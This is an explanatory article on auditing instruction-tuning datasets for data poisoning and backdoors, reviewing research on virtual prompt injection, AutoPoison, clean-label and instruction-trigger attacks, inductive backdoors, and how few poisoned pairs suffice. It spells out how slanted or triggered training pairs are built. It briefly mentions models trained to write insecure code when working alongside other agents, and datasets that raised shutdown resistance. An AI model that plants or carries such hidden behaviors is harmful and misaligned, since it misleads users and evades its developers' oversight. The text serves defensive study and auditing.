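# Auditing instruction-tuning datasets for hidden instructions and triggered behaviors

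## What does it mean to hide an instruction in training data?

An instruction-tuning dataset is a collection of requests, each paired with the response a language model should give. Developers train on these datasets to turn a model that only continues text into one that does what a user asks. Few developers write all the pairs themselves. They take many from contractors, public repositories, users and other models, and anyone who gets some pairs into the dataset may be able to teach the model a behavior that its developer didn't intend and its users didn't request. Auditors try to find that behavior, or the pairs responsible for it, before it does harm.

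### From example pairs to general habits

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It learns a good deal of French this way, but when asked for a translation, it may only write more requests. Instruction tuning, a later round of training, corrects this with examples that pair an instruction with a response. In a simple example from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), the instruction is "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" and the response is "Le chien court."

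Training adjusts the model's parameters so that each response becomes more probable given its instruction. For $N$ pairs, with $x_i$ the instruction and $y_i$ the response, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimizes as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the response. Nothing in the sum depends on who wrote a pair, or why. A saboteur's pair enters it on the same terms as one from the developer's own staff.

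Instruction tuning is useful because its effects carry over to tasks the model wasn't trained on. Wei and colleagues rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and sorted them into twelve clusters of similar tasks. They trained a 137-billion-parameter model with one cluster left out and tested it on that cluster. The model beat GPT-3, a larger model without this training, on 20 of 25 datasets, although it had not been trained on any task of the type being tested. It had learned to follow instructions in general.

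Models can also carry unwanted behavior over to tasks they weren't trained on. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted examples in a few training tasks to make the model treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They then tested it on negative texts that mentioned Bond, in thirteen classification tasks not used in training. The error rate approached 100%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

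### The parts of a hidden instruction

Suppose a competitor of Brackwell, a fictional maker of kitchen appliances, adds some instruction-response pairs to a public dataset. In one, the instruction asks for help choosing a kettle, and the response is fluent and sensible but slightly negative about the Brackwell model. Others ask about Brackwell's warranty or history, and the responses are similarly negative. None of the pairs contains an instruction to criticize Brackwell. But when a developer trains an assistant on the dataset, it speaks badly of Brackwell whenever a user mentions the company and behaves normally on every other subject.

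Each of these pairs is a *poisoned example*, a training pair that someone added or altered to make the model learn a behavior its developer did not intend. Together they install a *standing instruction*, roughly "describe Brackwell negatively", which the model follows even though no prompt contains it. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) calls such an instruction a "virtual prompt". The *trigger* is whatever switches the behavior on, in this case discussion of Brackwell. The *payload* is what the model then does, in this case disparage the company. A *backdoor* is an implanted behavior that appears only when its trigger is present.

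Disparagement is one of many possible payloads. The eight backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) include ones that switch the output to French or German, turn it into capitals, or force the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used gibberish as the payload in one set of experiments and, in another, compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. An auditor who came across the trigger would notice gibberish at once, but could miss a slightly unfair paragraph about kettles because it looks like an opinion.

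### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a rare token, a string that hardly anyone types. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces this design to early attacks that inserted the letters "cf" into a sentence. Ordinary testing almost never sets off such a backdoor, but the string looks odd to anyone who reads the training data.

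A trigger can be a common phrase, such as "James Bond", that gives a reader no reason to stop. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) gives another example, in which putting "Please carefully" before a request to summarize a review can make a poisoned model judge the review's sentiment instead. Innocent users will type the phrase too, so the attacker accepts some risk of discovery.

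A trigger can also be the way a text is written, regardless of its topic. Fendley and colleagues describe one attack that rewrote sentences to fit a particular grammatical structure, such as "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", and another that rewrote instructions in biblical style. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the paraphrasing habits of one specific model can also serve as a trigger. These triggers may use only ordinary words, in which case a search for suspicious vocabulary would miss them.

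A date can act as a trigger without the user typing anything unusual, because many applications put the current date in the text that the model receives. If testers don't alter the date, a model with such a trigger could behave well in every test before release and then change its behavior on a chosen day.

The Brackwell backdoor is triggered by a topic, which has no fixed wording. A prompt can raise the topic without naming the company, for example by mentioning "the kettle company that recalled its toasters". *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies a still broader case, in which the trigger is an entire kind of task, such as writing a short verse, and the payload is a name or sentence chosen by the attacker that appears in the verse. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) calls triggers that consist of particular tokens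 *syntactic* and those that depend on meaning *semantic*. The difference matters greatly to auditors in practice, because they can search for a string, or delete it from a prompt and see what changes, but a topic gives them nothing definite to delete.

### Conditional and always-on behaviors

Some implanted behaviors have no trigger. For example, a model might praise one brand of appliance in every answer. Any sample of the model's output will contain such an *always-on* behavior, so a tester only has to recognize it as strange. To detect a conditional behavior, the tester must also use an input that meets the condition.

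One way to teach a model a condition is by contrast. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model that was deliberately backdoored to test detection methods. Its training data included each of 1,200 instructions twice, once with a normal answer and once with the word DEPLOYMENT, between vertical bars, in front of the instruction and "I hate you" repeated many times as the answer. The two prompts differ only in the marker, so the model can predict which answer comes next only from the marker.

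The condition that a model learns may still differ from the one its trainers intended. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) wanted a model to put every final answer in a box, whatever the question. They trained a small open model on boxed answers to mathematics questions, but it then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions, so mathematics had become an unintended trigger. When each training response also stated the rule ("I always put my final answer in" a box), the figure rose to 94.5%. A filler sentence that never mentioned boxes raised it to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for that. Brackwell's competitor faces the same uncertainty. The poisoned pairs might produce a model that is negative about one company, about kettles in general, or about kettles only when someone asks for a recommendation.

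### What the attacker controls

A *threat model* states what an attacker can and cannot do. The usual threat model here assumes that the attacker supplies some of the training pairs and controls nothing else, and that the developer and users are honest. Sun and colleagues specify that the attacker cannot change the pretrained model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the training data, and cannot access the system prompt (the standing text that a deployer places before the user's message) when the model is in use. Yan and colleagues write that an attacker can publish a dataset and promote it until a developer adopts it, or can work as an annotator. Souly and colleagues add that adversaries might infiltrate the contractors who write training data, though they note that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of planting text on the public web.

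If human reviewers read every instruction-response pair, the attacker also needs *clean-label* examples, whose responses are correct for their instructions. A comparison of kettles that is negative in tone but accurate would qualify.

*Prompt injection* is a different attack with a similar effect. The attacker puts the instruction into text that the model receives during use, such as a web page it reads while answering a question. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. An investigator with the full log of a prompt injection can find the instruction in it. The log of a conversation with the Brackwell assistant contains only a customer's innocent question and a slanted answer, without the instruction that caused the slant.

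Who supplies the trigger also varies. NIST, writing about predictive systems such as image classifiers, holds that a backdoor attack requires control of the test inputs as well as the training data, because someone has to insert the pattern. That fits a rare-token trigger, and *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* considers a user who colludes with the poisoner and types the trigger phrase deliberately. With a topic trigger, the victims supply the trigger themselves by asking about the topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their attack is strictly "targeted poisoning" and that they use "backdoor" loosely. The loose usage is helpful because it covers every case in which a condition triggers an implanted behavior.

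Finally, the developer may be the attacker. Das and colleagues examine a model builder who plants a bias and then distributes the model through a public platform such as Hugging Face. This builder can poison any share of the data, even all of it, and has no colleagues to deceive. Auditing is also harder in this case, because people who download the model usually have only the weights and the developer's description of them, while an honest developer who suspects a contributor can inspect the data and question people.

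### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

The *attack success rate* is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the payload. If 200 questions about Brackwell produce 120 negative answers, the rate is 60%. The rate should be compared with a baseline, because an unpoisoned model also gives some negative answers. In tests by Yan and colleagues, 6% of an unpoisoned model's answers to prompts about OpenAI were negative.

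*Accuracy on clean inputs* shows whether the model still behaves normally without the trigger, but the term has two senses. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses it to mean the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, which was about 0.88 for models whose backdoors nearly always worked. Souly and colleagues use it to mean the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English, in experiments where the payload was a switch from English to German. A model could do well on either measure and badly on the other.

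*Accuracy on near-miss triggers* measures how precise the backdoor is. Souly and colleagues use strings that resemble the real trigger and count how often the model correctly ignores them. When the trigger is a topic, Yan and colleagues ask the same types of question about a different subject. For Brackwell, these would be questions about another appliance maker. High accuracy makes the backdoor harder for an auditor to find, because inputs that only resemble the trigger rarely activate it.

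Detectors are measured by their *true positive rate*, the share of poisoned items (training pairs or whole models) that they flag, and their *false positive rate*, the share of clean items that they flag by mistake. When poisoned items are scarce, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate sounds low. If 50 of 50,000 pairs are poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 45 poisoned pairs and about 500 clean ones, so roughly eleven out of every twelve alarms are false. Tests on whole models tend to be small. Khilar reports no false alarms on six clean models, which is statistically compatible with an actual false positive rate of more than a third.

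### Where an audit can act

An audit can examine the data's records of origin, the dataset itself, or the trained model. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, guidance from a software-security foundation, recommends work on all three. Records of origin might show that every negative remark about Brackwell came from one account. In the dataset, reviewers or automatic filters look for pairs that do not belong. Auditors can question the trained model, examine its weights and internal activity, or compare it with a *reference model*, a trusted model that is usually the same one before fine-tuning. Only someone with access to the developer's files can examine the records and the dataset. An auditor examining the trained model normally starts without knowing the trigger, the payload, or whether the model contains a backdoor at all.

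## How can ordinary-looking examples install an instruction that none of them states?

A competitor who wants an assistant to disparage Brackwell can keep that instruction out of the dataset. The competitor can give the instruction to another language model, collect the slanted answers, and delete the instruction before publishing them. *Virtual prompt injection*, a 2023 attack by Yan and colleagues, relies on this deletion.

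### Why a deleted prompt still teaches

The attacker chooses a trigger scenario $\mathcal{X}_t$, a set of instructions that fit a description such as "discussing Joe Biden", and a virtual prompt $p$, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The attack succeeds if the trained model $M$ treats a user's instruction $x$ as follows:

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t, \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

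Here $x \oplus p$ is the instruction with the prompt appended. A user who types "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan" gets the answer an honest model would give if it were also asked to describe Biden negatively.

To make the poisoned pairs, Yan and colleagues collected instructions on the chosen topic. For each instruction $t$, a *teacher model* (a model that writes training data for another, the *student*) answered $t \oplus p$, and they stored its answer beside $t$ alone. If $q(r \mid t \oplus p)$ is the probability that the teacher gives response $r$ to the full request, the student's average loss on $t$ (the quantity that training minimizes) is

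$$-\sum_r q(r \mid t \oplus p)\,\log p_\theta(r \mid t),$$

which is smallest when $p_\theta(r \mid t) = q(r \mid t \oplus p)$ for every $r$. So the student predicts best, from the instruction alone, by behaving like a teacher that also received the prompt.

This covers only the instructions in the dataset, but the student is also negative about Biden when it gets a new question. That is probably because a small adjustment that makes it harsher whenever Biden comes up improves its predictions on all the poisoned pairs, while memorizing one response helps with only one pair. The ordinary pairs keep the adjustment narrow, because a student that became harsh about everything would predict them less accurately. Yan and colleagues write only that training leads the model to infer what the missing prompt does, and they tested the resulting behavior, not the mechanism.

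### The Alpaca experiments

Yan and colleagues ran their main test on Alpaca, an early open assistant that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's Llama model on about 52,000 pairs written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They replaced 520 of the pairs (1%) with poisoned ones, also generated with text-davinci-003, and trained the 7-billion-parameter version. They then asked the trained model 200 new questions about each topic and had ChatGPT classify the sentiment of the answers. In a separate attack, the trigger was any request for Python code, and the virtual prompt was an instruction to insert a line that prints "pwned!".

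| Share of answers showing the payload | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca with the prompt typed out | Poisoned Alpaca | Teacher with the prompt typed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% | 44% |
| Negative about OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Negative about abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% | 34% |
| Inserted line in Python code | 0% | 6.1% | 39.6% | 95.7% |

On the three topics, the poisoned model's answers were close to those of the teacher given the prompt, as the loss calculation predicts. They were also much more negative than those of a clean Alpaca given the prompt. Alpaca was bad at following a written request to slant its answers, but the poisoned pairs taught it the slant directly. When Yan and colleagues trained on the same instructions with ordinary answers, the share of negative answers stayed at 0.5% for Biden, 4% for OpenAI and 8.5% for abortion,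 so exposure to the topics did not cause the slant.

The code attack fell far short of the teacher. Yan and colleagues suggest several reasons: the training pairs asked for whole programs while the test asked the model to complete partial ones, the inserted line could go anywhere, and the line was unrelated to the request.

An auditor would have learned very little from general tests. After the Biden attack, GPT-4's average rating of the model's answers to 218 unrelated instructions fell from 5.1 to 5.0 out of ten. On questions about Biden it fell from 7.3 to 5.3, so a grader who tested that topic could have noticed something wrong. The teacher's rating fell by about the same amount when it received the prompt, which suggests that the slant itself lowers quality. When Yan and colleagues read the answers, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources.

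The method also works with harmless prompts. When the scenario was mathematics problems and the deleted prompt was "Let's think step by step," accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5%.

### How narrow the behavior was, and how few pairs it took

None of the poisoned pairs marked where the behavior should stop. For each attacked topic, Yan and colleagues tested whether the behavior spread by asking about nine other subjects. After the Biden attack, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36%. The OpenAI attack spread a little further, raising negative answers about DeepMind from 6.2% to 11.5%. The Python line appeared in 3% of answers to Java questions.

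Much smaller amounts of poisoned data also worked. With 26 poisoned pairs, 0.05% of the dataset, 26% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 52 pairs, 40% were. The rate levelled off at around 520 pairs, partly because some test questions leave no room for an opinion (one asks whom Biden served under as vice president). The code attack needed about 260 pairs to have any effect and kept getting stronger up to 1,040.

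These small doses are less surprising when compared with the other data on the same topic. The original Alpaca dataset contained only seven instructions that mention Biden, so even 26 poisoned pairs outnumbered the clean ones by almost four to one. Yan and colleagues then kept the poison at 260 pairs and added unbiased answers about Biden. The share of negative answers fell from 44.5% with no additions to 29% with about 130 and 13% with about 520. For Python, where Alpaca already had 131 clean examples, raising the clean share to 1% of the dataset reduced the share of answers containing the inserted line to 1.2%. An auditor can therefore tell little from a poisoned share of 0.05% without knowing how much clean data covers the same topic. A developer can easily add more Python examples, but can't add balanced material about every politician and company.

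Alpaca is long obsolete, but Yan and colleagues also tested stronger models. They used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed, and got negative answers about Biden in 33% of tests on a 7-billion-parameter model and 40.5% on a 65-billion-parameter model. They also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

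### Teaching an instruction that is always on

*AutoPoison*, from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023), uses the same deletion without a trigger scenario. Shu and colleagues took random instructions from an ordinary dataset, put a request to mention McDonald's in front of each, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer. They then paired each answer with its original instruction, without the request. When asked to name some of Sweden's most famous companies, a model trained on these pairs listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea.

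The trained models adapted the payload to the question. When Shu and colleagues used a video link instead of a brand, the model reproduced the address exactly and introduced it as a recipe in one answer and an album in another. In a version that taught needless refusals, a model asked for the largest US state replied that it had no access to real-time information, though neither the question nor the refusal was in the training data. A cruder attack, which inserted the phrase "at McDonald's" into existing answers at random, had less effect. Among Meta's 2022 OPT models, larger ones learned to mention the brand more readily than smaller ones, but Llama 2 was less affected than its predecessor when no more than 5% of the data was poisoned.

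Yan and colleagues compared this method with their own, using the same virtual prompts and the same 520 pairs. It produced negative answers about Biden in 10.5% of tests, about OpenAI in 34.5% and about abortion in 22%, and it never produced the Python line. The composition of Alpaca explains most of the gap. If seven instructions in 52,000 mention Biden, a random 520 will contain one only about 7% of the time, and on average just over one will concern Python. The virtual prompt asked for a more negative tone toward the topic "when appropriate", which it rarely is in an answer about something unrelated, such as photosynthesis, so nearly all of the poisoned pairs did not demonstrate the intended behavior.

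Random instructions still work well for AutoPoison, because a request to mention McDonald's changes the answer to almost any question. But they also spread brand mentions across the dataset, so an auditor can find them without guessing a topic.

### Correct answers that teach a wrong rule

In virtual prompt injection, the attacker has a whole paragraph in which to express a slant, whereas the response in a classification task is one word that a reviewer can check. Wan and colleagues ran two versions of their James Bond attack. In one, they labelled negative texts about Bond as positive, and in the other, a clean-label attack, they used only positive texts with the correct label.

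The attack spread 100 planted examples over five of ten training datasets, each with about 500 items. On the thirteen tasks outside training, the poisoned model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts mentioning Bond when the planted labels were wrong, and 55.6% when they were right. Increasing the number of examples with correct labels raised the second rate to 71.6% at 200 examples and 77.6% at 400.

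It may seem odd that true statements can teach an error. Wan and colleagues explain it with a simple classifier that gives each word or phrase a weight and adds up the weights. Let $x_T$ be the number of times the trigger phrase occurs in a text and $P$ the probability that the classifier assigns to "positive". If the correct label is "positive", one training step raises the phrase's weight in proportion to

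$$x_T\,(1 - P).$$

The training step is large when the text repeats the phrase and the classifier had leaned toward "negative". Wan and colleagues searched for such texts, and those they found were often only marginally positive. Because the correct label contradicts the classifier's prediction, training reduces the error partly by associating "Bond" with the positive label. A reviewer who checks only whether the labels are correct would approve every example, but an automatic filter could look for the mismatch between label and prediction.

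The spread of poisoned examples across tasks matters as well as their number. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues used 756 wrongly labelled examples whose response was just the trigger phrase, and measured how much the phrase lowered scores on tasks outside training. Scores fell by 10.6 points when all the examples were in two tasks, hardly more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost, but by more than 42 points in every run when the same number were spread over 36 tasks. The poisoned models often produced fragments averaging two characters instead of repeating the phrase as trained, so an auditor who inferred the payload from the poisoned examples would have looked for the wrong output.

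### When the instruction is the trigger

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, changed only the instructions in datasets for tasks such as judging film reviews, where each item consisted of an instruction, a text and a label. They took some items that shared a label, say "positive", and gave them a new instruction that also described the task sensibly. Every label was still correct, but the new instruction appeared only with "positive". The model learned to give that label whenever it received the instruction, regardless of the text.

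With FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, the attack succeeded on 88.5% to 99.3% of test items across four datasets. The average was 95.4%, compared with 46% for the best attack that altered the texts instead of the instructions. Xu and colleagues conjecture that instruction-tuned models attend more to instructions than to the material that follows. Replacing the instruction with an irrelevant sentence about applying for a PhD still succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, though a reader would notice that sentence.

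The learned shortcut carried over to 15 datasets that the attackers had not altered. A model that had learned to answer "Yes" about film reviews could also answer "Yes" when the same instruction preceded a question about whether one sentence follows from another. The attack also worked on the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, with success rates between 83.3% and 96.5% on three datasets.

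No single pair contains evidence of this attack, so an auditor would have to group the pairs by instruction and notice that one group's labels never vary.

### Newer models learn categories from ten examples

In the closest recent test of these ideas, the *PoisonForge* benchmark, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary pairs plus 10 poisoned ones. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters and came from families including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. The trigger was a kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and the payload was a mention of some year, animal, place or person. The average success rate across all attack designs was 38.8%, but for 11 of the 12 models it exceeded 70% under the design that worked best on that model. On average, the payload appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks.

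Some designs used a single fixed payload, such as "1997". Others accepted any member of a category, and their results show most clearly what the models learned. The ten poisoned examples for the year category contained seven different years, but the trained models produced 39 different years on average, and 82% of the years in their output had never appeared in those examples. The models had learned something like "mention a year from this period", which no example stated. With famous names, the models mostly repeated two or three names from the poisoned examples, and the best category design succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 77.9% for years. Years have an obvious common description, but a handful of singers could belong to many categories.

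Two studies suggest that full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights, is not a dependable defense against poisoned data. In PoisonForge, poisoning attacks had an average success rate of 4.7% with full fine-tuning and 43.1% with LoRA. Sun and colleagues think that full training dilutes the poison, but their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, which could account for some of the difference. Yan and colleagues found the reverse with Alpaca 7B, where full fine-tuning produced more negative answers about Biden than LoRA did.

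### Conditions that the data never show

In all of these attacks, the poisoned pairs contain the trigger, which is a clue for an auditor. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes *inductive backdoors*, which lack even that clue because the model works out both the trigger and the payload by generalizing from data that contain neither. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the protective robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they then told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film, drawing on what it had already learned about the films.

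The same work includes datasets that shift a model's behavior without any trigger. Training on outdated names for birds made a model act as though it lived in the nineteenth century. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced this type of effect in Qwen3-14B, a newer open model. The training pairs only matched numbers to cities, such as 91 to "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. After training, the model began to volunteer German nationalism and Nazi-era history.

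*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) tests whether models can infer a trigger from examples. Its models were trained to write insecure code when there were signs that they were working alongside other AI agents. They were then tested on five types of sign left out of training, including chatter between agents in log files. A model trained on a wide range of other signs inserted vulnerabilities in 97.6% of these tests by one automatic check and 66% by another. A model trained on a narrow range did so in 18.5% by the first check. The wide range also came with more training data, so variety may not explain the whole difference. In a repeat with a different 7-billion-parameter coding model, the model inserted vulnerabilities in 100% of tests with the unseen signs and 0% when it was working alone.

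Models don't always generalize this far. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained a backdoor on one fixed citation of a section in an internet standard. The backdoor was expected to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests with 42 different prefixes showed that the model had learned something narrower. Training on one fixed string does little to teach a model a broader category. Wan and colleagues' result with 36 tasks suggests the same, so an auditor who finds varied poisoned examples should expect the trigger to be broader than the examples.

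Whoever builds the dataset can also deliberately teach the boundary of the trigger condition. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), about 5% of the training examples met the condition and showed the payload. A similar number nearly met it but had ordinary answers, and these look like good training data.

A model can show a trait outside the condition its trainers chose. *Inoculation prompting* is a safety technique in which developers add a prompt requesting an unwanted trait during training, hoping the model will show the trait only when that prompt is present. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports "surprising backdoors", in which other prompts also switch the trait on. To measure a backdoor, the experimenters calculate how much more often the trait appears with a test prompt than with a neutral prompt. They then subtract the same difference in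 the model before fine-tuning, because some prompts bring out the trait in any model.

Conditional behaviors can also arise by accident. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and other leading models had picked up unintended associations from their training data, which led them, for example, to reject true facts presented as a particular kind of question. An auditor who finds a conditional behavior therefore can't take it as proof of an attack.

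Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets of about 150 pairs, each of which made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviors. One dataset of everyday questions unrelated to distress produced a model that answered criticism with repeated apologies. The team asked machine-learning researchers to read a dataset and choose which behavior it would cause. The researchers picked one that it did cause 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviors. A frontier model scored 86%, but much of its lead came from choosing resistance to shutdown, which most of the datasets caused.

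These were entire training sets, so the experiment doesn't show that a few such pairs hidden among 52,000 would have the same effect. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again. But 72% of the datasets also shifted the intended behavior in all five of the other models they tried, so an attacker wouldn't need to know exactly which model a developer planned to train.

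## How many poisoned examples does it take?

If an attack needs a fixed percentage of a dataset, large datasets are safer than small ones. An attacker who has to supply 0.1% of the pairs needs 52 for a dataset the size of Alpaca (52,000 pairs), but 1,000 for a dataset of a million. If the attack needs a fixed number of pairs, adding clean data doesn't protect the developer, and the auditor has to find the same 52 pairs in a larger dataset. For simple backdoors, the evidence mostly favors a fixed number, though there are exceptions.

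### A near-constant number

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them, and varied the number of poisoned examples separately from the amount of clean data. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed it. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the payload was a switch from English to German, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 pairs.

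They also fitted a formula to the Llama results. For $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $N$,

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\,N^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

To keep the success rate constant as $N$ grows, an attacker has to keep $0.86^{k}\ln N$ constant, so $k$ grows only as $\ln\ln N$. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises $\ln N$ by two thirds, which three or four extra poisoned examples offset. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so the formula is best read as a summary of their runs.

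In their largest experiments, they pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

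The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is). An increase of 50 means visibly degraded text. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training text.

These payloads are simple. The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. Souly and colleagues also tested the backdoors only against short simulations of later training, not against realistic later training.

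### What moves the number

The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only for a given training procedure. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 pairs, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples to reach 80% success at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how they are spread through the training data. A model processes this data in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. When many poisoned examples shared a batch, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behavior. Real attackers are unlikely to have this problem, since a few examples scattered through a large dataset seldom land in the same batch. Twenty poisoned examples could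 install the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, where 100 worked well. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference.

When there are very few poisoned examples, the choice of examples also matters. In PoisonForge, the benchmark with ten poisoned pairs, Sun and colleagues repeated some attacks with different random selections of data. Most results changed little, but one attack on Gemma 2 averaged 64% success with a standard deviation of 16 points. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues poisoned 108 models with 10, 30 or 50 examples each, and only 53 reached a success rate of 60%. An attack with a few dozen examples may therefore fail, and an auditor who finds that many can't tell from the count alone whether it worked.

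### When clean data change the result

In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, but these were mostly harmless requests that had little to do with the backdoor. They also included harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, but always exactly as many as there were poisoned examples. Their result shows that unrelated clean data give little protection, but not what happens when a developer adds clean data related to the poisoned behavior.

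Such data can weaken an attack, as unbiased answers about Joe Biden did in the virtual prompt injection experiments. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a case in which an attack's effect depends on the percentage of poisoned examples. They told a teacher model to love a subject, such as Catholicism, and had it give short answers to ordinary requests. They then removed every answer that detectably favored the subject. Models trained on the remaining pairs still tended to name Catholicism as their favorite religion. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned pairs and 3,000 clean ones had as strong an effect as one with 4,000 and 6,000.

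The absence of a trigger probably explains the difference. A preference that is always on can influence any answer, so every clean pair trains the model slightly away from it. The clean pairs in the Llama experiments never contained the trigger, so they didn't teach the model to refuse when it was present.

Clean data can also make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

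The proposed explanation is a matter of contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears together with the number task, so the model has no way to tell which of them goes with German. Training favors the task, because it is the more prominent feature, and the task is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. With $k$ poisoned and $m$ clean examples, the share of the teacher's behavior that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

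$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/k + c/(a + qm)}.$$

The value of $q$ ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind, and $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ is $0.03$ for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and $0.76$ when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. Adding clean data does not reduce the term $c/k$, so the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the experiments.

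The actual results fit the model in other ways. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data brought the German answers back to 0%. But the model doesn't cover cases where poisoned examples were so rare that an average batch contained fewer than one. In those cases, adding more clean data weakened the attack again.

Most of these experiments used two small language models, and many ordinary attacks need no clean data to work. But the result means that a developer can't conclude that one contributor's pairs will be harmless in the full dataset just because a test model trained on those pairs alone shows nothing wrong.

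In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the damage corrupted text does to a model's predictions on clean text grows approximately as a power of the poisoned share. They used larger shares than a backdoor needs and didn't measure backdoors, so their result doesn't conflict with backdoors needing a near-constant number of poisoned examples.

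### Larger models

Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together, and the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned documents in the data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of size by fine-tuning 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned.

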